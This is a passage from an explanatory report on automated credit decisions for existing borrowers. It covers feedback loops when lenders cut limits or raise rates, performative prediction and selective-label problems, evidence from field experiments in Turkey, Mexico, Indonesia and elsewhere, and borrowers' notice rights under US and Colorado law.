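Here r(t) is the borrower's risk of default in period t, in percentage points above her usual level. The lasting shock s is the part of this extra risk that would exist whatever the lender did. The lender chooses g, how much it tightens credit terms for each extra point of risk, and k is how much risk each unit of tightening adds.

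Suppose the late wage is the start of a lasting cut in her working hours, which by itself adds 4 points to her risk. The lender takes $75 off her original $2,000 limit for each extra point, so her limit falls by $300, to $1,700. Suppose also that every $100 of cuts adds two-thirds of a point to her risk. The $300 cut then adds 2 points, bringing her extra risk to 6. Under the same rule, the total cut grows to $450 and her limit falls to $1,550, which is below what she already owes. Her extra risk then rises to 7, then 7.5, and eventually levels off at 8, with a limit of $1,400.

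In this example, g is $75 per point and k is two-thirds of a point per $100, so gk is 0.5. Setting r(t+1) equal to r(t) gives a resting level of s ÷ (1 − gk), which is 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8. Other values of gk give very different results.

| gk | Extra risk in the first four periods (points) | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4, 2, 3, 2.5 | about 2.7 |
| 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 4, 7.2, 9.8, 11.8 | 20 |
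| 1 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | no ceiling |

Raising gk from 0.5 to 0.8 more than doubles the final increase in risk and makes it take longer to develop. At 0.5, the increase is within half a point of its final level by the fourth period, while at 0.8 that takes until the seventeenth. If gk were 0.8, a lender that adjusted limits monthly and reviewed the results after three months would see an increase of 9.8 points, less than half the final amount.

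When gk is 1 or more, the extra risk has no upper bound in the model. In practice, a probability can't exceed 100% and a lender can't cut a credit limit below zero, so the linear model is a fair description only of the early rounds. A temporary shock also has a different effect from a lasting one. If her pay is late just once and gk is 0.5, the extra risk fades from 4 to 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, though more slowly than if the lender had done nothing.

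The negative row shows the case where tightening lowers risk. If the borrower would have spent the rest of her limit on bets and then defaulted, removing that credit leaves her with 2.7 extra points instead of 4. *Multi-Treatment-DML* found a link between larger limit increases and higher risk, which gives this possibility some support. But withholding an increase is different from taking away credit that someone already relies on, so the result does not apply directly to cuts.

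The sign and size of k depend on the borrower and the change, so they cannot be derived from the algebra alone. On the same account, k may be positive for a rate rise and negative for a limit cut. A lender cannot determine k from its ordinary records either. If it tightens terms for every borrower with a late wage and sees risk rise by 8 points, the cause could be a shock of 8 with no loop, a shock of 4 with gk at 0.5, or a shock of 1.6 with gk at 0.8. To distinguish these cases, the lender would need to compare those accounts with ones it left unchanged.

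### Predictions that change what they predict

Sociologists and economists wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies long before lenders automated credit decisions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) expressed the idea mathematically for machine learning. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Their opening example is a bank that charges a risky applicant more, which increases her risk further.

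Machine learning normally involves finding the model with the smallest error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. For example, a lender that changes its model will treat people differently and collect different outcomes. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data gives back the same model. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error when each model is measured on the data that its own use produces.

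Their biased-coin example can be recast as a toy credit market. Half of borrowers carry a warning flag. Without the lender's influence, the chance of default is 50% plus μ for flagged borrowers and 50% minus μ for the others. The lender forecasts 50% plus or minus θ, and its forecast moves each group's true chance a further ε times θ away from 50%. The stable model has θ = μ ÷ (1 − ε), the same form as the resting level in the one-line model above.

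With μ at 10 percentage points and ε at 0.3, flagged borrowers would default 60% of the time if left alone. Under the stable model the lender forecasts about 64%, and about 64% default. The optimal model has θ = μ ÷ (1 − 2ε), so the lender forecasts 75%, and 67.5% of flagged borrowers default. That forecast is further off on average, yet the total squared error is smaller, because lopsided outcomes are easier to guess. So a lender could account fully for its own influence and still do more harm to flagged borrowers, if all it wanted was accuracy. (In this symmetrical toy, the others default less by the same amount.)

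Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the data's sensitivity to changes in the model is below a ratio that depends on the shape of the error measure. If the data react more strongly, retraining can fail to settle. In one of their examples, the best forecast alternates forever between 1 and 0. In the one-line credit model, the extra risk similarly alternates between 4 and 0 when gk is −1. The lender lowers the credit limit and prevents the trouble, concludes from the good results that the risk has gone, and restores the limit, after which the trouble returns.

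As one remedy, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests predicting a borrower's default risk separately for each possible interest rate, such as 20% and 30%. The lender would need records of similar borrowers who paid different rates for reasons unrelated to their risk. If it has always charged riskier borrowers more, it cannot tell from its data how much the higher rate itself added to their risk. Borrowers may also change their payment patterns to suit the model, which the survey considers harder to fix.

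Raising rates can also change which borrowers stay. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market in which safer borrowers are more likely to leave when rates rise. The chance of default at any given risk score stays the same, so the pool becomes riskier only because the mix of borrowers changes. A lender that raised rates on existing loans could see the same effect if its safer customers refinanced elsewhere, and might mistake the riskier pool for proof that the increase had been needed.

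### When more credit hurts

Performative prediction is about whether forecasts come true. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) had already studied how lending decisions affect borrowers. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. If repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 150, for instance, a loan raises her expected score only if her chance of repaying is above 75%.

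A lender has a break-even point too. If it earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default, it needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. It will then refuse everyone a loan is expected to hurt, and some people a loan would help. Liu and colleagues proved that, under a mild assumption, a profit-maximising lender never lowers a group's average score. Rules meant to help a disadvantaged group could lower it. If the lender had to approve both groups at the same rate, it might lend to people with a 70% chance of repaying and leave them worse off on average. Depending on the numbers, such a rule could raise the group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

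The reassuring result about profit holds only if the lender's break-even point is above the borrower's. A lender charging enough interest to profit from borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying would have an incentive to make loans that hurt them. Liu and colleagues also assume that a refusal leaves the borrower's score unchanged. That is reasonable for a new loan, since a refused application has only a small effect on a score, but not for a limit cut that raises utilisation overnight. Their model can include this harm if it is given a separate effect for people who are turned down.

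Later research has modelled how such effects accumulate. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending policies that give different weight to the lender's losses and to fairness between groups, and judges each policy by the population it would create. On real credit-score data, a lender that gave fairness little weight could have both reduced its losses and been fairer by giving fairness more weight. The calculation counted defaults as losses, but not the refusal of good borrowers. The gain comes from borrowers on whom the lender would roughly break even, and it depends on whether lending to them leaves them cheaper to serve than refusing them would.

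In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which people apply less often when lenders keep refusing their group. They trained lending programs on several definitions of fairness. When the goal was to approve creditworthy people in both groups at equal rates, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. One version trained for equal wealth closed the wealth gap, served nearly everyone, and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit.

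That favourable result is partly due to how the simulator treats default. Borrowers gain wealth when they repay and lose nothing when they default, so no loan can make anyone poorer. Real defaults bring fees, debt collectors and damaged credit records. A policy of lending to nearly everyone would look worse in a simulator that included these harms.

### The loans nobody made

A lender sees repayment only from people it lends to, so the data for its next model depend on its past decisions. A 2017 paper about bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem "selective labels." A court likewise learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases him.

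A lender's repayment records can leave a wide range of possible default rates across all its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made to LendingClub, a US online lender, in 2012. LendingClub funded 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those loans, or 16%, defaulted. It rejected the other 337,277 applications. The default rate across every application would have been about 2% if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, and about 89% if none would have. Any narrower estimate depends on assumptions about how many of them would have repaid.

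Lenders often make such assumptions through reject inference, which uses statistical methods to guess how refused applicants would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one attempt, which used 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted, and refused those it judged most likely to default. The study concludes that the data cannot identify how the refused applicants would have repaid, so more computing power would not help.

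Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a lender that retrains only on accepted borrowers can end up as far from the right model as its method allows. In lending terms, their proof describes a market where everyone would repay, but nine people in ten have irregular pay. The lender's model is so simple that it can't raise the scores of people with regular pay without lowering everyone else's. The lender starts with a slight preference for regular pay and lends only to the tenth of people who have it. They all repay, so each retraining strengthens the preference. If the lender could see everyone's repayments, the preference would disappear. Instead, 90% of good borrowers go without loans, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

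Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious correction in which the lender takes a plausible range for each refused applicant's chance of repayment and trains its model against the worst case in that range. In their lending experiments, the results came close to those of retraining with every outcome visible. However, the method's performance depends on the range used. A range from 0% to 100% always includes the true chance but gives the lender very little information.

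Fairness tests have the same limitation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for all applicants. If a lender wrongly refuses many creditworthy carers, comparing the carers it accepted with its other customers will not reveal the mistake. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a second model to fill in the missing outcomes for refused applicants, so its results depend on whether that model is right.

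The direct solution is to lend to some people the model would refuse. In experiments with two machine-learning methods and three real datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how severe the loop was, at almost no cost. Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would never run this test, but the quality of the lender's rejections improved when it approved some.

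The problem is milder for existing borrowers. A cardholder whose limit falls still has a balance to repay, so the lender sees whether she repays or defaults under the new limit. But it doesn't see what she would have done if the limit had stayed the same.

### Why a harmful model can look accurate

Suppose the borrower whose hours were cut usually has a 5% risk of default. The lender's first model, trained on records from before it began cutting limits, correctly forecasts an increase of 4 percentage points for people in her position. The lender cuts their limits, and their default rate rises by 6 points. Its analysts conclude that the model underestimated the risk and retrain it. The new model forecasts an increase of 6 points, the lender cuts limits further, and the actual increase is 7. In the next round, the forecast is 7 and the increase is 7.5. Each round looks like an improvement because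 the error shrinks from 2 points to 1 and then to half a point. Eventually the model forecasts an increase of 8 points and the rate rises by 8, with half of that increase caused by the lender's own cuts.

At that point the model is well calibrated, meaning its forecasts match the share of people who default. It will also rank borrowers better than before. The table below assumes 1,000 borrowers with reduced hours, whom the model flags, and 1,000 others. AUC measures how well a model ranks defaulters above everyone else.

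| Lender's response to flagged borrowers | Defaults per 1,000 flagged | Defaults per 1,000 others | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 50 | 0.58 |
| Cuts that add to their risk (gk = 0.5) | 130 | 50 | 0.62 |
| Cuts that lower their risk (gk = −0.5) | 77 | 50 | 0.56 |

The harmful policy has the best AUC and the helpful one has the worst, because borrowers are easier to rank by risk when the lender widens the gap in risk between flagged borrowers and everyone else.

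van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out the general pattern for medicine. One of their examples is a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook but respond best to the treatment. Withholding it shortens their lives, and the survival forecasts look as good as ever. In their simplest setting, with a single yes-or-no feature, suppose doctors used to treat nobody and now treat only high-risk patients. A higher AUC then means that the treatment harmed those patients, and a lower one means that it helped. If doctors used to treat everyone, the meaning reverses. A lender therefore cannot interpret a change in AUC without knowing what it did to borrowers before.

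Calibration is also an unreliable test of whether a policy helps borrowers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on it has changed no outcomes. If a limit cut worked, the original forecasts would become too pessimistic, and a manager who noticed the mismatch might well blame the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape outcomes while making forecasts that no efficient statistical test can distinguish from what happens.

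Missing data can also make a model look better than it is. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) retrained credit models on the borrowers that earlier versions had accepted. Precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that were right) and recall (the share of actual positives it found) improved over time, but unfairness also grew. In their 2026 experiments, according to *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reject inference could raise accuracy while recall fell sharply. Different metrics were misleading in the two studies, so a lender can't protect itself by choosing another metric calculated from the same incomplete data.

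A lender can appear to improve when its borrowers' finances get worse. Valdrighi and colleagues found this in their work on delayed costs when they scored the lender on accuracy, counting each refusal of someone who would have repaid as a mistake. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 60 of whom would have repaid. If the refusals leave them so short of money that only 40 of the 100 could still repay, the lender's count of mistakes falls from 60 to 40.

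A lender has some reason to care about the loop because it bears part of the cost. Under the earlier profit formula, with the same assumptions about losses and a 9% risk of default, cutting this borrower's limit from $2,000 to $1,700 is profitable only if it raises her risk by less than about 0.8 percentage points. The cut in the worked example raises it by 2 points, so the lender loses money and would want to stop once it knew. If the cut raised her risk by half a point, the lender would gain even though she would be more likely to default, and a perfectly accurate model would recommend the cut.

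## What studies show about changing limits, rates and repayment schedules

To tell whether tighter credit causes defaults, researchers need borrowers whose terms changed for reasons unrelated to their risk. They have found or created such groups for changes to credit limits, interest rates and payment schedules. Most of these studies tested only the effect of changing the terms, often at random, and not the software that decides when to change them. The clearest exception is an experiment in which a Turkish bank exempted randomly chosen customers from its automatic rule.

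### An automatic limit rule with a random holdout

The bank's software regularly checked all card customers and picked out those due for a higher limit. A customer qualified if the bank expected to gain from the increase, her risk score was good enough, she had not fallen behind on payments in the past, and enough time had passed since she opened the card and since her last increase. Many customers had agreed in writing to automatic increases, and the bank raised their limits without asking again.

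In *Consumption Response to Credit Expansions*, Aydin (2022) added a random draw to this rule. Of 45,307 customers who had passed the other tests, the bank held back 12,683 for nine months from September 2014 and let the other 32,624 continue through the process as usual. The average credit limit increase was about $1,600, or 145% of average monthly income.

Customers borrowed 11 cents of each extra dollar of credit in the first quarter and 28 cents by the third year. About 72% already had at least as much unused credit as the increase gave them, so most had not been held back by their old limits.

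The higher limits did not measurably raise default. After nine months, the share of customers at least 90 days late was 0.01 percentage points higher in the group eligible for increases, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, according to Aydin's appendix. After three years the difference was 0.11 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 0.7. By then the comparison was also weaker, because the bank had resumed automatic increases for the customers it had held back. The gap between the two groups' limits had shrunk from about 4,080 lira to 755, adjusted for inflation.

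This is good evidence that a cautious rule for raising limits can be safe for the customers it selects. It provides little evidence about borrowers in difficulty, because the rule was designed to exclude them, and the bank did not test lowering limits.

The Turkish records also suggest that heavy use of a credit limit is often temporary. Among customers who were using at least three-quarters of their limits a year before the experiment, only 27% were still doing so when it began. The bank had already screened out people who had fallen behind, so the share among all heavy users would be higher. Even so, a lender that assumes people using 80% of their limits will keep doing so will be wrong about many of them.

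### Who borrows against a higher limit

*Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025) examines automatic limit increases using records from 2014 to 2024 at 26 large banks, which hold more than 70% of US credit card balances. About 12% of cards receive a higher limit each year, and banks initiate about four in five of these increases without a customer request.

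Banks often give risky customers a small limit and raise it later. The average limit on a card held by someone with a subprime credit score starts at $700 and reaches $2,700 five years later. Part of that increase occurs because weaker accounts close and drop out of the average. Among subprime cards that stayed in the data through 2024, the average limit rose from $1,300 to $2,300.

Each quarter, the banks initiate credit limit increases for nearly 4% of customers who carry debt from month to month, compared with 2% of those who always pay in full (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026, *More Credit, More Debt*). Customers in the two groups are equally likely to ask for an increase and get it, so the difference seems to come from the banks' own choices. People who carry debt equal to 30% to 70% of their limit are the most likely to receive a bank-initiated increase. Carrying a moderate balance improves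 the odds about as much as a credit score 70 points higher. This fits the profit formula described earlier, since someone with a moderate balance pays interest and still looks likely to repay.

Bord and colleagues could not see the banks' software, so they inferred how it selected customers from who received limit increases. They also found that at banks whose annual reports mention AI and machine learning more often, limit increases support a larger share of customers' card debt. Counting words in annual reports is a crude measure of how a bank uses AI, and banks that mention it more may also differ in other ways.

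How customers use extra credit depends heavily on their finances. Gross and Souleles (2001), in *Do Liquidity Constraints and Interest Rates Matter for Consumer Behavior?*, used records of thousands of US card accounts from several issuers. They found that debt rose immediately after a limit increase, most for people near their limits but also for people well below them. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions?*, used 8.5 million US accounts to compare people just above and just below 743 credit-score cut-offs at which limits jumped. These people are nearly identical except for their limits, so the comparison is almost as good as assigning limits at random. Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, estimated how debt responds to limit increases among Mexicans with little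 credit history.

| Study | Country | Extra debt per 100 of extra limit | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aydin | Turkey | 11 in the first quarter, 28 by the third year | Random holdout from an automatic rule |
| Bord and colleagues | United States | About 30 | Accounts with and without an increase, not chosen at random |
| Agarwal and colleagues | United States | 59 after a year for the lowest credit scores, none for the highest | Cut-offs in credit scores |
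| Castellanos and colleagues | Mexico | 32 on average, 59 for the heaviest users of their limits, 22 for the lightest | Limit changes the researchers judged unrelated to demand for credit |

Economists disagree about whether this extra debt harms borrowers. Aydin argues that people like to keep some unused credit for emergencies, and that a higher limit leaves them better off because they can borrow more while keeping the same reserve. Bord and colleagues suspect that many borrowers lack self-control and end up with more debt than they wanted.

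Borrowing behaviour alone can't settle this, so Bord and colleagues built a model that includes people with and without self-control problems. Most limit increases in the model go to people with these problems, because they are the ones who carry balances. Customers who use little or none of their credit nearly always benefit from an increase, while those with moderate or high utilisation, the group US banks seem to prefer, are frequently worse off. But the researchers assumed that some borrowers have self-control problems, and set the strength of those problems to match national debt figures. The model therefore estimates how much harm automatic increases do if that assumption is right, but doesn't test it.

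Borrowers may also take a higher limit as a sign that their income is about to grow. Bord and colleagues cite Yin (2022), which shows that people do this. In Turkey this inference would have been wrong, because customers' later income growth was almost the same whether or not the bank had raised their limits.

### Cutting limits

US banks cut credit card limits much less often than they raise them. In a typical quarter, about 0.5% of active cards have their limits cut and 4% have them raised, according to Bord and colleagues. Between 2014 and 2024, cuts outnumbered increases only in the second quarter of 2020, at the start of the pandemic. About a third of the cuts that banks initiate are on cards unused for at least a year, where they probably do little harm.

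Credit limit cuts can be large for people who use their cards. The CFPB examined more than five million credit records covering the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the pandemic, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights impact of credit card line decreases on consumers* (2022). The median cut was 75%. Issuers were four times as likely to cut the limits of people who had recently missed a card payment, but 67% of the people whose limits were cut had not recently missed one.

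The 67% has an innocent explanation, although consumer advocates could read it as a sign that issuers punish good customers. Most cardholders are up to date, so even a policy aimed at people who have fallen behind will reach many who haven't. Issuers also want to act before a borrower misses a payment. The figure shows that borrowers with unblemished records can still face cuts, but it does not show whether the cuts were justified or what happened afterwards.

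To isolate the effect of cutting a credit limit, researchers need cases where the lender made the cut because of its own problems. Chava, Ganduri and colleagues (2023), in *Shocked by Bank Funding Shocks*, found such cases in data on nearly all US consumer credit cards. Banks that had trouble raising money from other financial institutions reduced their customers' limits. Customers who could get credit on other cards made up some of the loss. The rest lost more of their total credit, for longer, and borrowed less.

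Cutting a credit limit reduces debt, most of all for people who cannot borrow elsewhere. It is unclear whether this protects or harms them, because Chava and colleagues' main findings concern credit and borrowing, which fall in either case. Aydin found that people close to their limits tend to save to get further from them when credit is tight, which is some evidence that cuts protect borrowers. But the Turkish customers in that study were in good standing, and a borrower whose wages have stopped may have nothing to save.

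There is less evidence on cuts to credit limits than on increases, although cuts worry borrowers most. Researchers can't estimate the effect of cuts by reversing the results for increases, because a person who borrows 30 cents of each new dollar of credit won't necessarily repay 30 cents for each dollar taken away.

### Raising and lowering interest rates

The experiment by Castellanos and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence on interest rates. It covered 144,000 existing customers of a large Mexican bank, which had marketed its card to people with little or no credit history. From March 2007 to May 2009, the bank randomly assigned each customer an annual interest rate of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%, and a minimum monthly payment of 5% or 10% of the debt. Customers had previously paid about 55% interest, with a minimum payment of 4%. The new rate applied to existing debt as well as new purchases.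 The letter telling customers their new terms did not mention an experiment or an end date.

The trial tested the effect of different rates, but no software adjusted these terms in response to what borrowers did. A lender would need to add its own rule for deciding which borrowers get which rate.

Within 26 months, 19% of the customers with a 45% interest rate and the lower minimum payment had defaulted. Cutting the rate to 15% reduced default by only 2.5 percentage points. Regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted a fall of 8.6 points over the first 18 months, and the actual fall was about 1 point. After the experiment, all customers returned to the same terms, but those who had been charged the low rate continued to default less for nearly three years.

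The people who benefited had been using most of their credit limits when the experiment began. Those who had held the card for less than a year did not benefit, although 36% of them defaulted at the higher rate, twice the share among those who had held it for more than two years. Castellanos and colleagues suggest that newer customers value the card more because they have fewer other sources of credit. If so, they would try to keep it at any of these rates and default only when they had no choice.

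Economists compare trials using an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in default divided by the percentage change in the interest rate. In Mexico it was 0.20, so a 10% cut in the rate would lower default by about 2%. Castellanos and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.27 for a South African trial by Karlan and Zinman (2009), in which a lender separately varied the rates on current and future loans. Their estimates for other studies range from 0.01 to 2.2.

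That range matters a great deal for a lender that raises rates when risk rises. Suppose the borrower with reduced hours now has a 9% risk of default, up from 5%, and the lender raises her rate from 20% to 30%. With the Mexican elasticity, the increase would add about 0.9 points to her risk, a mild feedback loop. With an elasticity of 2.2, it would add almost 10 points, compared with the 4 points added by her reduced hours. The Mexican figure is the better guide for a credit card sold to people with short credit histories. One of the high estimates comes from a microlender with a default rate below 1%, where a large percentage change amounts to very few extra defaults.

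Some lenders might defend a rate rise as a way to discourage further borrowing. Gross and Souleles found that US cardholders borrowed less when their rates rose. In the long run, a 10% higher rate was associated with about 13% less debt, and less than half of that reduction came from moving balances to other cards. But cardholders responded less to rate rises than to cuts, and those near their credit limits responded less than others.

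In Mexico, higher rates led to more debt. Customers bought less on the card, but interest on what they already owed more than offset this. Raising rates is a poor way to reduce debt for poorer borrowers who are paying off an old balance. For this group, the Mexican result deserves more weight than the US one because it comes from a lottery.

The Mexican bank only lowered rates, and it chose customers who had made at least the minimum payment in each of the previous six months. A rate rise just after a borrower loses her job could do more damage than one would expect from these averages. However, Castellanos and colleagues note that their null result for newer customers agrees with work by Nelson (2025) on a US lender that changed its customers' rates.

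### Larger payments and later due dates

The same Mexican experiment shows that one change can raise default at first and lower it later. Customers whose minimum payment doubled from 5% to 10% of their debt began to miss payments within a few months, and each missed payment added a 350-peso fee to their debt. Defaults started to rise in the ninth month, and by the end of the experiment the default rate was 0.8 percentage points higher than among customers with the lower minimum. The whole increase came from customers who had been using the largest share of their credit limits. The bank automatically cancelled the card of anyone who paid less than the minimum three months in a row, and customers could not appeal.

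After May 2009 the bank restored the old minimum payment for everyone, and the pattern reversed. By the end of 2014, 41% of the comparison group had defaulted at some point. The share was about 1 percentage point lower among customers who had spent two years making larger payments. The researchers think this is because those customers had built up less debt. This later benefit is less certain than the earlier harm. If larger payments made no long-run difference, a gap this big would occur by chance about one time in 20.

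On average, larger payments increased defaults over the first two years but reduced them by the final count, so a bank's conclusion would depend on when it measured. Customers pushed into default in the first year were probably not the ones who benefited later, so the eventual gain doesn't compensate them. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that a default made a customer 65 percentage points less likely to have a new loan a year later. The alternatives were poor, since informal lenders in Mexico charged an average of 291% a year.

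*Liquidity Constraints, Consumption, and Debt Repayment* (Agarwal, Hadzic and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result in Turkey, where debt and delinquency fell after the government raised minimum payments. The results may differ because the Mexican bank's cardholders had low incomes and few other sources of credit, so they were less able to pay more each month.

Moving a loan's due date can help even when the amount due stays the same. In *Are Borrowers Paid to Repay?*, Hu, Song and Yu tested this in 2021 with 3,402 borrowers from an Indonesian app lender. All had salaried jobs and 28-day loans, typically at annual rates of 100% to 300%. After the lender approved the loans, the researchers randomly extended some due dates by one or two days at no charge, so that those loans fell due on or just after payday. Borrowers saw the new date in the app, and the lender sent everyone the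 same reminders.

Hu and colleagues gave the same extension to borrowers whose payday was at least ten days from the due date, because an extra day or two might help any borrower pay on time. Borrowers whose due date moved past payday were 5.6 percentage points less likely to pay late than this comparison group. The lender's usual late rate was 19%. The effect was larger for small loans and for borrowers with low credit ratings or a record of paying late.

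The researchers assigned due dates at random, so this trial also isolated the effect of changing the terms. A lender with a daily bank feed could easily automate this change, and the trial suggests it would gain by doing so. Hu and colleagues mainly measured whether borrowers paid on time or within a week of the due date. They did not measure whether borrowers then had enough money left for the rest of the month, which is an obvious concern if a lender collects on payday at such high rates.

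Longer delays have more mixed results. Hu and colleagues cite a trial by Field and colleagues (2013) in India, where a microlender gave small-business owners two months before their first repayment. The owners invested more and later earned higher profits on average, but they also defaulted more. A lender that judged the grace period only by repayment would miss the higher profits. Hu and colleagues also cite Barboni and Agarwal (2021), who found that a flexible contract improved business results without harming repayment, because financially sophisticated borrowers tended to choose it. A lender that imposed the same flexibility on everyone should not expect the same result.

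### Small loans by phone

Digital lenders in Africa decide on loans automatically. *Translating Digital Credit Transaction Data into Consumer Protection Supervision*, Putman's toolkit for regulators from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, summarises several studies of whether their customers benefit. In Kenya, digital loans helped people cope with small emergencies. In Nigeria, borrowing made people happier and reduced signs of depression. Borrowers in Malawi reported better financial health, although many did not understand the terms of their loans.

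These encouraging results weaken any argument that automated small loans are harmful in general. However, they concern access to a loan, not what happens when software later cuts the amount or moves the payment. Since people benefit from this credit, losing it could hurt them, but the benefits of a first loan don't show how large that harm would be.

Putman also reports that borrowers in Mexico defaulted less when they had to wait longer for their money, perhaps because the delay gave them time to think about repayment. This is evidence against instant decisions, at least for some borrowers. Another study, by Shema (2021), suggests that digital borrowers may take on too much debt as their limits rise.

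A South African lender tested access to credit more directly by asking loan officers to approve some randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally have narrowly refused. *Expanding Credit Access* reports that these applicants were better off on a wide range of economic and personal measures in a follow-up survey, with some evidence that the loans were profitable. This suggests that the lender had been turning away people it could have helped without losing money. Loan officers made these decisions, so the trial cannot show how well an automated system would have chosen, but a lender that tightens terms for everyone just below a cut-off risks the same mistake.

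### When tightening causes default

All these effects can usefully be compared with the effect of losing a job. Castellanos and colleagues matched the Mexican cardholders to social security records and found that 43% of those in formal jobs lost one. To separate the effect of job loss from the habits of people who tend to lose jobs, they looked at workers whose employers had made large staff cuts. Losing a job raised the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points over the next 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point change in interest rates over the same period.

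Job loss does more damage than a higher rate or a larger minimum payment because it takes away more money. Castellanos and colleagues calculated how much each change reduced the cash a borrower had available. For every 1,000 pesos lost over 18 months, default rose by between 0.36 and 0.51 points, whichever of the three changes caused the loss. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that an automatic adjustment can be judged by how much cash it takes from the borrower and when.

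On this evidence, tightening credit terms raises default when borrowers who are already using most of their credit must pay more immediately. The average effect is small because most borrowers can afford the higher payment. For those who can't, it can lead to missed payments and fees, and eventually default. Tightening protects borrowers when it slows the growth of their debt and they can manage the payments. Withholding an automatic limit increase may be the gentlest way to do this because it doesn't require borrowers to pay more, though it can hurt a borrower who would have used the extra credit to get through an emergency.

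Lenders also can't assume that easier terms will help the borrowers most likely to default. In Mexico, a much lower interest rate did not reduce defaults among the newest customers, who were also about a third more likely than long-standing customers to lose a formal job. A small monthly saving on interest will not replace a lost wage, and a borrower who has lost her whole wage may need a much larger reduction in payments than any of these trials offered.

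The borrower whose pay arrived nine days late is using 80% of her limit, so she resembles the people who defaulted because their payments rose. The Indonesian trial is a good reason for her lender to move her due date to after payday. The Mexican trial provides good reasons not to raise her minimum payment or her interest rate. Neither trial selected people because they were in financial difficulty, and the effects could be larger for someone who is.

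Her lender would have much less evidence to guide a cut in her limit from $2,000 to $1,700, because none of these experiments randomly cut the limits of borrowers like her and then counted the defaults. The cut would take no cash from her this month, but it would reduce the credit she has left for emergencies from $400 to $100. A lender that already makes such cuts automatically could measure their effect on defaults by exempting some accounts at random, as the Turkish bank did when it withheld increases.

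## Notice, reasons and human review for the borrower

Suppose the lender's software cuts the borrower's limit from $2,000 to $1,700 even though she is up to date with her card payments. Depending on where she lives, she may have a right to be told about the cut, to get reasons for it, to correct wrong data, and to have a person reconsider the decision. Legislators wrote most of these rights with refused applicants in mind, and the rights apply unevenly to changes in existing loans.

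### Being told about the cut

In the United States, ECOA requires lenders to notify applicants of adverse action, and Regulation B counts existing borrowers as applicants. Adverse action includes an unfavourable change to a borrower's account, unless the change affects all or substantially all accounts of that class. Cutting one borrower's credit limit because her wages arrived late is therefore adverse action. The lender has 30 days after the cut to send the notice, so the borrower may first learn of the cut when a shop declines her card.

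Regulation B does not require an ECOA notice for action a lender takes in connection with inactivity, default or delinquency on the account. If the borrower had missed last week's card payment, the lender could cut her limit without sending one. This is reasonable when the missed payment is the only cause, because she already knows about it. But a lender with a daily bank feed may also have acted on her wages, her other debts or her payments to a betting firm, and she would not find that out. The exception generally does not cover action based on a past delinquency, and it does not cover delinquency with a different lender.

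The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when the lender relied on a report from a consumer reporting company. The notice must name the company, explain that the borrower can get a free copy of the report and dispute it, and include any credit score the lender used. A bank that watches its own customer's current account has no such report to disclose. A borrower whose wages arrive late will therefore learn less from the notice if her card and current account are at the same bank than if her lender had relied on such a report.

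The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, goes further. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, including lending decisions. A lender must give notice that it uses such software, though a prominent link is enough. After an "adverse outcome", the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language, and to explain the borrower's rights.

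Until November 2026, it was unclear how far the rules under Colorado's act would apply to existing loans. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), defined a lending service as extending credit and several other activities, but did not list servicing or collection. The version the attorney general adopted on November 19 lists both, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Borrowers in arrears stand to gain most, because the act has no equivalent of ECOA's exclusion for delinquency. A Coloradan who has missed a payment could therefore be entitled to a notice under state law even when ECOA doesn't require one.

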